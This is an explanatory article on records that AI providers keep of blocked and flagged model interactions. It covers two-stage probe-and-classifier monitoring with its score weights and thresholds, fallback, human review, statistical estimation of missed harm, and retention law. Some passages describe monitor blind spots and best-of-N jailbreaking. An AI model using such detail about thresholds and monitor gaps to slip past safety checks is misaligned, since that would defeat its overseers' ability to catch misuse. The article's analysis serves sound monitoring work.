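# What records of blocked and flagged AI interactions reveal, and how to use them

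## How a blocked or flagged interaction becomes a record

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, screen users' requests and the models' answers. This screening creates records of requests a model declined, answers an automated filter cut off, and conversations a human reviewer checked and closed. Providers use these records to find misuse, correct their own rules, and decide whom to ban or, rarely, report to the police. Outsiders mostly see them as totals in transparency reports or as evidence in court cases.

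Each record comes from one stage of the screening, and the information recorded differs by stage. For example, suppose a student uploads a textbook chapter on viruses to a homework app and asks for a summary. The company behind the app has no model of its own, so its software sends the chapter and the question to a model provider through an API, the interface that lets one company's software call another's. The request may also pass through a cloud host such as Amazon Web Services (AWS).

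### Refusals and blocks

Providers train their models to decline some requests, and a *refusal* in the strict sense is the model itself declining in its answer. A refusal comes back as ordinary text and leaves very little other record, so anyone who wants to count refusals has to search for them. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* advises customers to search outputs for typical refusal wording or have a model grade the answers, and warns that refusal behavior varies even between versions of the same model family.

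*Guardrails* are automated checks around the model that can stop, alter or reroute an interaction. Many are *classifiers*, separate systems that score a request or an answer for a given kind of harm. An input classifier scores the student's question and chapter before the model starts, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model produces it. A *block* occurs when a guardrail stops the request or the answer. A *flag* marks an interaction that may break a rule, but the provider can still let it run.

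Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses the word "refusal" more loosely, to include blocks by a classifier. When a classifier blocks a request, the business receives an identifier, the model's name, a stop reason that reads "refusal", a category, a short explanation and a count of tokens (the word fragments that models process), according to *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic page for software developers. The five categories include "cyber", "bio" and "general_harms", and the category is empty when the block fits none of the five. The documented response has no score and no classifier version. The maker of the homework app would learn that the request fell under "bio", but not whether it was a borderline case. AWS passes the same category and explanation to customers who use Claude through Bedrock, its service for hosted models.

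Such a block returns the web code 200, meaning "OK", so monitoring that looks for errors misses it, and Anthropic tells developers to log these events separately. Cloud hosts add their own guardrails. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a filter for child sexual abuse images whose blocks return an error, code 400. A business on Bedrock that counts errors will therefore find AWS's blocks but not Anthropic's. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier for the same material that runs separately from Anthropic's filters.

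### Inside a two-stage classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in some detail an Anthropic classifier system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Running an accurate classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the team first screens exchanges with a classifier that needs less.

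The cheap stage is a *linear probe*. While a model generates an answer it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. It also averages its score over successive tokens, which keeps one odd word from setting it off. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a small language model that the team trained for the purpose from Claude Haiku 4.5 and that scores the answer together with the request. The system then combines the two scores:

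z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Each z is a logit, a score on the log-odds scale, where zero means even odds of harm and a higher score means harm is more likely. The probe keeps slightly more than half the weight even after the more compute-intensive classifier runs. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and an outside classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two outside classifiers do, so the combination catches more than either alone.

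From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the team ran the system on live traffic as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores real requests without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The full system flagged 0.05%, which the team also calls its refusal rate because the system would stop these exchanges in normal use. A log that kept every first-stage hit would hold about 110 entries for each exchange the full system flagged, so it matters a good deal which stage produced an entry.

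The paper compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for an earlier published system, but the improvement is smaller against the previous-generation system in its own comparison, for which it reports 0.073%. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final design improved more clearly on cost and resistance to attack. All these rates also depend on where engineers set the threshold.

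The 50 exchanges include both correct and incorrect decisions. A *false positive* is a harmless interaction that a guardrail flags or blocks, and a *false negative* is a harmful one that it fails to flag. The log of flags doesn't mark which entries are false positives, and it doesn't contain false negatives. Anthropic's billing rules give a small hint about where false positives occur. The company charges for a request blocked before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, and as of September 2026 those categories included biology but not cybersecurity.

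Whether a block is correct also depends on the rule. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the ride-hailing company Uber runs on its customer-facing assistants. Uber can set it to reject anything outside an assistant's job, so a rider who asks a booking assistant for medical advice may be blocked, and Uber counts that block as correct even though nobody meant any harm. For each interaction, the system logs the decision, the assistant, the boundary checked, the policy version, how long the check took and the final outcome. It keeps raw prompts out of the routine metrics. Pal and colleagues warn that block rates are not error rates. Uber estimates errors by having people independently judge a sample of interactions.

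### Fallback, and text that nobody typed

A student whose request is blocked may still get an answer from a less capable model, which is called a *fallback*. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a biology request blocked on Claude Fable 5 may go to Claude Opus 5, and a request about offensive hacking techniques may go to the older Opus 4.8. Some blocked requests get no fallback. For example, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers stop attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning outright.

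In Anthropic's own apps, fallback is on by default. The user sees a notice, the reply shows the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. In the API, fallback is off until a developer sets it up, so the same chapter could produce a slightly weaker summary in the Claude app and an empty response in the homework app.

According to both support pages, the classifiers check everything that goes into the model, including stored memory, web search results, files and material from connected services, and any of it can trigger a fallback. Our student typed one harmless line, so if the classifier reacts, it is probably reacting to the chapter. The response the business receives names a category but not the passage that triggered it, so "bio" in the log doesn't necessarily mean that the user asked about biology.

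The number of records also doesn't always match the number of triggers. If a user switches back to the stronger model, the original text is still in the conversation and may set off the same classifier again, so a single passage can produce several blocks. In the API, for about an hour after a fallback, later requests in that conversation go straight to the model that answered if they have fallback enabled. These turns carry no fallback marker because no model declined them, so a count of markers will miss them. A developer can still identify them from the per-attempt list in the response.

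Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that, at launch, Anthropic put fallback at under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% from the two-stage trial, which is a share of single exchanges on a different model with a classifier for weapons alone. A Fable 5 session can contain many requests, and the model has several broad classifiers.

### Later review, and what happens to the account

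An exchange that the classifiers let through may still be flagged days later. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns show up only when software can analyse many requests together, so the company stores the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for a limited period and runs automated checks on them. A flag from these checks may concern a pattern across an account, in which any single message can look innocent.

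The next stage is *escalation*, which means passing a flagged case to a human reviewer or a more senior investigator. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes reviewers who look at the flagged message, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or send it on for closer review. At Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, reviewers "either confirm or correct" the classifier's decision. Human review is usually the first point at which a record is labelled as a true or false alarm. These labels cover only cases the system flagged, so they do little to uncover false negatives. Review also creates its own records. Anthropic, for example, logs every time an employee opens a retained conversation.

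If the reviewer finds a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account, may close the user's other accounts, and allows an appeal. In the most serious cases it reports the user to the police on its own initiative, which is called a *referral*. Its stated test is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Cloud hosts deal with businesses and often start by asking the customer a question. Google Cloud says its staff may contact the customer for clarification, and AWS may email the account holder to ask how the business is using the service.

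Those questions matter because every earlier stage leaves out intent. A classifier score describes only text. AWS tells its customers that safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malice from legitimate need, such as that of police analysts who read threats, health workers who process crisis notes and moderators who review user reports. OpenAI similarly says that automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". A human reviewer has more context but still has to infer a purpose from a conversation. Even a ban records only the company's judgement that someone broke a rule, which doesn't establish what they meant to do.

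### Who can see what

The homework company, the cloud host and the model provider each see a different part of the exchange. The homework company knows its students and can keep complete logs. Google Cloud, for example, lets a business save samples of its own requests and responses, including those exchanged with Claude, in its own database. The cloud host and the model provider mainly see a business account. Microsoft runs its abuse monitoring at the level of the customer's Azure resource, and a separate feature can tell end users apart only if the business chooses to send a "user" field. Without that field, ten flags on the homework app could come from one persistent student or ten unconnected ones.

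The text of a flagged exchange ends up in different places depending on the route the request took. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* covers Azure's marketplace for AI models, and Microsoft has separate terms for the OpenAI models it hosts.

| Route | Where retained text sits | Who may read flagged text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered Claude models, direct from Anthropic | Anthropic | A small group of approved reviewers | Anthropic |
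| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS staff | AWS |
| Claude Fable and Mythos on Google Cloud | Google Cloud | Google staff, possibly Anthropic | Google Cloud |
| Claude models hosted on Azure | Azure | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Azure | Microsoft staff, not OpenAI | Microsoft |

When Claude models are hosted on Azure, flagged text stays on Azure, while classifier scores and identifiers go to Anthropic's systems. Each request has two identifiers, one from Microsoft and one from Anthropic, and Anthropic asks customers who need help to provide both.

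These arrangements change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a business could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only if it agreed to send its prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS's current documentation says that AWS does not share them with model providers. For Google Cloud, Google says that customers must enable sharing with Anthropic, but Anthropic says that the retained data stays in Google's cloud, and the two statements are hard to reconcile.

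Some customers have *zero data retention*, a contract under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers. The real-time classifiers still run on all their traffic, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, so a block can happen and leave no stored text for the provider to review. Anthropic and OpenAI are both building systems to address this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which Anthropic runs the detection, while the customer receives the flags, does the human review and can hold the logs. Unless the customer reports back, Anthropic will not learn which of its flags were wrong. OpenAI's system, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or responses behind it.

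### One record, field by field

Here is the entry a model provider might hold for the student's request after review. The weights come from Anthropic's two-stage system, and everything else is invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request identifier | 7731-A |
| Time | November 18, 2026, 14:02:11 UTC |
| Customer account | Homework company, no. 4471 |
| End-user identifier | (empty) |
| Model requested / model that answered | Model A / Model B |
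| Rule version | Biology, version 14 |
| Input length | 18,240 tokens |
| First-stage score / second-stage score | 2.1 / 0.4 |
| Combined score / threshold | 1.335 / 1.2 |
| Category | Biology |
| Action | Blocked before output, then fallback |
| Account action / referral | None / none |
| Reviewer's reason code | No violation, educational |

Someone can use the identifier and the time to match this entry with the homework company's own log, the only place that connects the request to a student. The provider has an account number, but the end-user field is empty, so it cannot tell whether the same person has triggered the classifier before.

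The two model names in the record show that the student did get a summary, but from the weaker model. The rule version matters because the same chapter might have passed under version 13. The version can also depend on the route the request took. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, its own platforms received the change before the cloud hosts did.

A one-line question takes perhaps twenty tokens, so nearly all of the 18,240 input tokens came from the chapter, the app's own instructions or earlier turns. The entry doesn't record how many came from each.

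Read as log-odds, the probe's score of 2.1 means about an 89% chance of harm, and the second classifier's 0.4 means about 60%. Their weighted sum is 0.55 × 2.1 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 1.335, just over the blocking threshold. A threshold of 1.4 would have prevented the block. The homework company receives only the category, the name of the answering model and the token counts, not this calculation.

"Blocked before output" means that the classifier reacted to the input, before Model A had written anything. The provider took no action against the account and made no referral, because the reviewer judged the block a false positive. "Educational" is the reviewer's interpretation of a textbook chapter and a one-line question, and nobody asked the student to confirm it.

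## What a count of flags can and cannot measure

The reviewer could settle one case by reading the student's chapter on viruses, but a safety team that collects thousands of flags a week usually has broader questions, such as how much harmful use there is and whether it is growing. The number of flags depends on both the amount of harmful use and how often the classifier errs. Harmful requests are a very small share of chatbot traffic, so mistaken flags can easily outnumber them.

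### Ten million conversations

*Prevalence* is the true share of conversations that are harmful, whether or not a classifier noticed them. *Recall* is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. As formulas:

prevalence = harmful conversations / all conversations

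recall = harmful conversations flagged / all harmful conversations

precision = harmful conversations flagged / all conversations flagged

false positive rate = harmless conversations flagged / all harmless conversations

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations in a week, and 1 in 10,000 of them is harmful. Its classifier has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, both of which would look good in a test report.

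| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

The precision is 900 / 10,899, or about 8%. There are about eleven false flags for every correct one, because 0.1% of ten million harmless conversations is about 10,000. A company with this classifier could truthfully say that its false positive rate is 0.1% or that 92% of its flags are false. The first figure is a share of all harmless conversations and the second is a share of all flags, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a quoted error rate. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the problem in a footnote to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

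The false flags also hide changes in the number of harmful conversations. If that number doubled to 2,000 the next week, the classifier would produce 11,798 flags, only 8% more. If it stayed the same but the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, the count of flags would rise by 9%. Someone who saw only the weekly totals couldn't tell which had happened.

Precision also depends on the share of messages that should be blocked, so a figure from a test set doesn't carry over to live traffic. Pal and colleagues report that the best version of Uber's guardrail had a precision of 96.3% on their benchmark, with a recall of 95.3% and a false positive rate of 3.6%. About half of the benchmark's messages should have been blocked. If only 1 message in 100 should have been, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 21%.

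### Block rates are not error rates

A guardrail could have a 5% block rate whether it is always right or always wrong. Uber uses its block rates only to find examples worth investigating. It calculates error rates from a sample that people judge, and Pal and colleagues explain how Uber builds that sample.

In their procedure, a stronger model first reads a sampled interaction and the assistant's permitted scope without seeing what the guardrail decided. People then judge the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree. They also judge a sample of the cases where the two agree, because two automated systems can make the same mistake. Uber reports that in production the guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and lets through fewer than 2% of those it should stop.

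An often-cited figure for Anthropic's classifiers shows how much information can be lost when a refusal count is treated as an error rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an improved version of the system, trained to block chemical-weapons content, on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than for the same model without classifiers, a net difference of about 19 conversations between two counts that each have their own sampling error. Anthropic's announcement said the rise was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues later cited the 0.38% as "a refusal rate", which leaves out the refusals the model already made without classifiers.

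Sharma and colleagues describe the rise as an increase in false positives, which is a reasonable approximation when refusals are much more common than harm. If 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful, a sample of 5,000 would contain 0.5 harmful conversations on average, so nearly all of the 19 would have to be mistakes.

The approximation gets worse as classifiers get better. The later two-stage system flagged 0.05% of traffic. At the same assumed prevalence and 90% recall, almost a fifth of its flags would be correct. A sample of 5,000 conversations would contain only two or three flags, far too few to measure that rate.

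### Working back from flags to harm

If a team knows the classifier's recall and false positive rate, it can in principle calculate the prevalence from the flag rate. Every flag is either a harmful conversation that the classifier caught or a harmless one that it flagged by mistake, so

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

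This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Researchers now apply it to language models that act as automated graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for that use. In the example, the flag rate is 0.10899%, so the prevalence is (0.10899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, which is the correct value.

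The problem is in the numerator, because almost all flags are false positives and the correction estimates harm from the small remainder. The table shows what a team would conclude if it always assumed 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, even when the true values differed. The true number of harmful conversations is 1,000 in every row.

| True values | Flags | Estimated harmful conversations |
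|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 10,899 | 1,000 |
| False positive rate 0.12% | 12,899 | 3,224 |
| False positive rate 0.08% | 8,899 | −1,224 |
| Recall 80% | 10,799 | 889 |

Underestimating the false positive rate by 0.02 percentage points more than triples the estimate, because 2,000 false flags then count as evidence of harm. Overestimating it by the same amount produces a negative number of harmful conversations. By comparison, overestimating recall by ten percentage points lowers the estimate by only 11%.

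The false positive rate is hard to measure that precisely. A team that labelled 100,000 harmless conversations would expect about 100 false flags, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. The plausible estimates would still range from a negative number, which is impossible, to about three times the true value.

The labelled conversations also have to resemble the traffic. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends the correction only when the labelled data are representative and numerous enough. The paper applies it to two arms of an experiment and accounts for the uncertainty in recall and false positives. The corrected difference between the arms could lie anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so either arm could have had the higher rate.

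When a classifier barely separates harmful from harmless text, its recall is close to its false positive rate, so the formula divides by a number near zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable.

Low recall is a problem even when there are few false positives. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge that looked for defects in the conversations of AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. With recall that low, a reported defect rate of 10% would imply a true rate between 29% and 56%. The paper treats this range as an order-of-magnitude illustration, because the formula behind it needs recall on single turns and the paper measured recall on defect patterns. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so the formula had no reported defects to correct. A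 flag rate near zero can mean that there is no harm or that the classifier cannot detect it.

When harm is rare, a team can often estimate it better by reading a sample of its flags. Suppose reviewers read 500 of the 10,899 flags and find that 8.3% are correct. The team can then estimate, without knowing the false positive rate, that about 900 of all the flags are correct, with a margin of error from roughly 640 to 1,160. Dividing 900 by a recall of 90% gives about 1,000 harmful conversations in total. The weak point of this estimate is the recall, because measuring it requires knowing how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

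### Looking for what the classifier missed

In the example, the 100 harmful conversations that the classifier missed are among nearly 10 million unflagged ones, or about 1 in 100,000. Reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations have about a 10% chance of finding at least one miss.

Reviewers who found no misses in a sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would learn very little. Under a common statistical rule, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. That rate would mean some 3,000 misses across all the unflagged traffic, so recall could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. To find around ten misses, reviewers would have to read a million conversations, nearly all of them private and harmless.

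Sampling by classifier score is more efficient. A conversation that scored just below the flagging threshold is more likely to be a miss than one that scored near the bottom, so reviewers read more of the high-scoring conversations and then adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose the top-scoring 100,000 unflagged conversations contain 60 of the 100 misses. Reviewers read 5,000 of these and expect to find three misses. Because they read one conversation in twenty, each miss counts as twenty, and finding three gives an estimate of 60. A random sample of 5,000 from all unflagged conversations would contain 0.05 misses on average.

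Pinterest uses a version of this method to estimate how often people see posts that break its rules. As Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, the company gives each post a chance of selection that rises with its number of views and its risk score, then divides each post's result by that chance before adding up the results. The score affects only which posts are selected, and a language model labels them separately. In three policy areas, the method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. If the risk score gets worse over time, the estimate becomes less precise but should stay unbiased.

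Even so, some misses will have low scores. In the example, 40 of the 100 misses are among the 9.9 million low-scoring conversations, and a sample of 5,000 from that group has only a 2% chance of including one. If it does, that one miss counts as almost 2,000, and the estimate jumps from 60 misses to about 2,000. Skipping the low scores would avoid these jumps, but the team would then be assuming that the classifier is right about them, which is what it set out to check.

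Pinterest therefore gives every post some chance of selection. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that weighting posts in proportion to their risk score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the score, which strongly favours the riskiest posts, made the margin nearly three times as wide as proportional weighting did. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two ideas by dividing the data into bands and sampling the most likely errors more often within each band, which protects the estimate when the scores are unreliable.

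The people or models that label the sample also make mistakes. If the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless conversations as harmful, the 10,000 reviews in the example will produce about ten false finds along with the three real ones. Dobi and colleagues similarly calculate for Pinterest that if the true prevalence and the labeller's false positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of the measured violations will be false. Labelling errors on rare violations tend to push the estimate up, so before Pinterest accepts a sudden rise as real, it labels the same posts again and sends the ones that most influence the result to experts. The experts usually find that the labeller's false positives are borderline posts.

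It is also hard to decide how much of a conversation a reviewer should read. OpenAI says that signals of self-harm and threats to others can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A reviewer who samples single messages may therefore mark each one as harmless and miss the pattern.

Miss rates are also rarely public. OpenAI alerts parents with linked accounts when a teenager's conversations suggest self-harm, but outsiders do not know how often those alerts fail, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens*. Even an accurate count of alerts sent would not show how often they fail.

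### Flagged conversations are not a fair sample

The classifier determines what goes into the log, so the log over-represents whatever the classifier recognises well. Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that monitors catch requests the model would refuse anyway more often than requests it would answer.

This distorts a log. Suppose the model refused 800 of the 1,000 harmful conversations in the example and answered the other 200, and the classifier catches 95% of the refused ones and 70% of the answered ones. These numbers are invented, but they keep the overall recall at 90%.

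| | Flagged | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refused | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Model answered | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

A team that studied only the correct flags would conclude that the model answered 16% of harmful requests. The true figure is 20%, because the model answered 60% of the harmful requests that went unflagged. Recall is 90% across all harmful requests but only 70% across those the model answered, where a flag would make the most difference.

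A percentage calculated from flagged conversations alone can mislead. If a third of the flags concern biology, biology may account for a third of the harmful use, or the biology classifier may simply have a lower threshold than the others. Reading every flag carefully would remove the false positives from that figure but not add the conversations the classifiers missed. To find those, the team needs a sample of unflagged traffic.

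### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health crisis or of heavy emotional reliance on the chatbot.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

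Even these small shares are a lot of people. With roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

OpenAI called the figures its current best estimates and said that they might change materially as its definitions and methods improved and as its users' behaviour changed. It also warned that small differences in measurement can have a large effect when the events are this rare, and that later figures may not be comparable. The categories overlap, so adding up the three user figures would count some people more than once. The figures also reflect signs in text rather than diagnoses.

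The two suicide figures also measure slightly different things. The user figure covers explicit indicators of potential planning or intent. The message figure covers explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Dividing one by the other therefore wouldn't show how many such messages a typical user in crisis sends.

OpenAI did not publish a precision, a recall or a margin of error with these estimates, so outsiders cannot correct them, but they can work out how accurate the measurement would have to be. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, the same rate as harm in the ten-million example. A detector with that example's false positive rate of 0.1% would have flagged about ten times as many messages as OpenAI reported. So either OpenAI's detector has a far lower false positive rate, or the company corrected the count. If it did not correct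 the count, a false positive rate of 0.005%, or one mistake in 20,000 harmless messages, would mean that half of the reported messages were false positives. Missed cases would make the estimate too low, and the published figures do not show which error is larger.

Counting users instead of messages can magnify a detector's mistakes, because each message a user sends is another chance to flag them wrongly. An error rate that is acceptable for messages may therefore be too high for users. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless messages, a typical user sends 30 messages a week, and one flagged message is enough to count the user. The count would then wrongly include about 0.03% of users, which is close to half of the 0.07% reported for psychosis or mania. OpenAI has not said how it turns flagged messages into a count of users, and it may well require stronger evidence than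 one message.

The selection problem also affects OpenAI's reported progress. OpenAI estimated that after an update to GPT-5, responses that fell short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common in these kinds of conversation. The estimate from live traffic covers only conversations that OpenAI's tools identified, and the model may have handled the ones they missed better or worse. Partly because real cases are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations, and it says that the error rates from those tests do not represent average traffic. The standard for a good response is also uncertain, since clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

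OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new estimates of how many were in crisis. Multiplying the old 0.07% by the new total gives about 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 70,000 more than The Decoder's figure. That increase comes entirely from growth in the number of users, and the calculation would show it even if the true share had fallen slightly.

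## What privacy allows: storage, access and analysis in aggregate

Reviewers have to read unflagged conversations to find the harmful ones that a classifier missed, and nearly all unflagged conversations are private and harmless. Reviewers can do this only while the provider still has the text and if its rules let them read it. Those rules differ between products, and Anthropic changed them twice in 2026 for its strongest models.

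### How long the records last

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then erases it within 30 days. ConductAtlas' *Post-Deletion Data Retention*, a page from a service that tracks company terms, lists policy violations, fraud prevention and security among OpenAI's reasons for keeping some deleted data longer. For businesses that use its API, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days in most cases. These logs can include prompts, answers and classifier outputs.

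Under its published policy, Anthropic can keep the text of flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven years. The same periods apply to its business apps.

| Product | Ordinary text | Flagged text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Longer after deletion in some cases | OpenAI, ConductAtlas |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm | OpenAI |
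| Claude for Work and similar apps | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable and Mythos for businesses | 30 days by default | Longer | Anthropic |

If Anthropic's two-year and seven-year terms applied to the homework record of November 18, 2026, the provider could keep the virus chapter until November 2028 and the scores until November 2033. Once the text was deleted, nobody could check the scores for the remaining five years. The reviewer had already judged that flag a false positive, but the published terms tie the longer period to the automated flag, not to a reviewer's finding. In the earlier example of ten million conversations, 92% of the flags were false. If a company used that classifier with these terms, most of the conversations it kept for two years would be harmless.

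Unequal retention periods also skew the archive. Unflagged API text is deleted after about a month, so a team that looks in autumn for what its classifier missed in spring will find only the text that was flagged. To find the misses, the team has to sample unflagged traffic before it is deleted.

A company can store text without letting its staff read it freely. Anthropic says that by default none of its employees can open the business conversations it retains for its strongest models. Approved reviewers can gain access to a conversation if it is flagged, and they cannot alter the log that records their access.

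### Zero data retention and the strongest models

Under zero data retention, OpenAI leaves a customer's prompts and answers out of its abuse logs. The exclusion covers "customer content", so classifier outputs may well remain. But without the text, OpenAI can't have a reviewer check a disputed flag or test a new classifier on last week's traffic. Uploaded files, batch jobs and saved conversations still leave stored data. OpenAI also keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material.

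The bigger loss for safety teams is the ability to compare requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. A classifier that sees each request alone may block most of them and miss the one that works.

For this reason, Anthropic required 30 days of retention when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, even for customers who had zero data retention for other models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that some companies, including Microsoft, restricted their internal use in response. Anthropic also told customers that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen business credentials. In such cases the account belongs to the victim, so a contract with a trustworthy customer offers little protection.

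In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described a different approach, Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The text stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with the customer's keys. The safety signal OpenAI receives contains only the type and severity of an alert. A customer who thinks an alert is wrong can send OpenAI the text.

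Two weeks later, after talks with more than 100 enterprise customers, Anthropic partly reversed its policy. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves, and offered a return to zero data retention until the scheme is ready. As of November 2026, Anthropic still applies the 30-day minimum by default to every Fable and Mythos model. Eligible customers can get the temporary exemption for internal business applications of Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's terms do not offer it for Mythos, although the title of Willing's article suggests otherwise.

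Anthropic may withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. OpenAI may, after written notice, make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer. OpenAI can then store the text in encrypted form without human review or, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, keep what its classifiers flag and have staff read it.

### Laws that shorten and lengthen storage

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mostly pushes providers to keep less data. Under the principle of *purpose limitation*, a company must state its purpose for collecting personal data and may not reuse the data for an incompatible one. A provider that stores conversations to catch extortion can't assume that it may also train models on them. *Minimisation* limits the data to what the purpose requires. A reviewer needs the text to check a flag, but a weekly count of blocks by category doesn't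 require any prompts.

Users can also ask for *erasure*. The company can refuse if, for example, it needs the data for a legal claim or has overriding legitimate grounds to keep it. Preventing abuse may be such a ground, but this is harder to argue when a reviewer has already dismissed the flag.

The GDPR protects personal data, not trade secrets, and it permits storage that has a legal basis and a limit. Willing therefore goes too far in writing that storing proprietary data violates GDPR requirements. A hospital may still find it hard to justify leaving patients' details with an outside company for 30 days.

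By contrast, the EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for logs from systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or grade students. Providers must design these systems to record events automatically. Both the providers and the businesses that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. A homework app that only summarises chapters is probably not high-risk, but one that grades the student's essay could be. If so, the app's maker could not rely on a model provider's 30-day logs and would have to keep its own. The Act does not generally require full prompts in these logs, so identifiers, times and decisions might be enough.

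These duties have not started. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and education, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment moved the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

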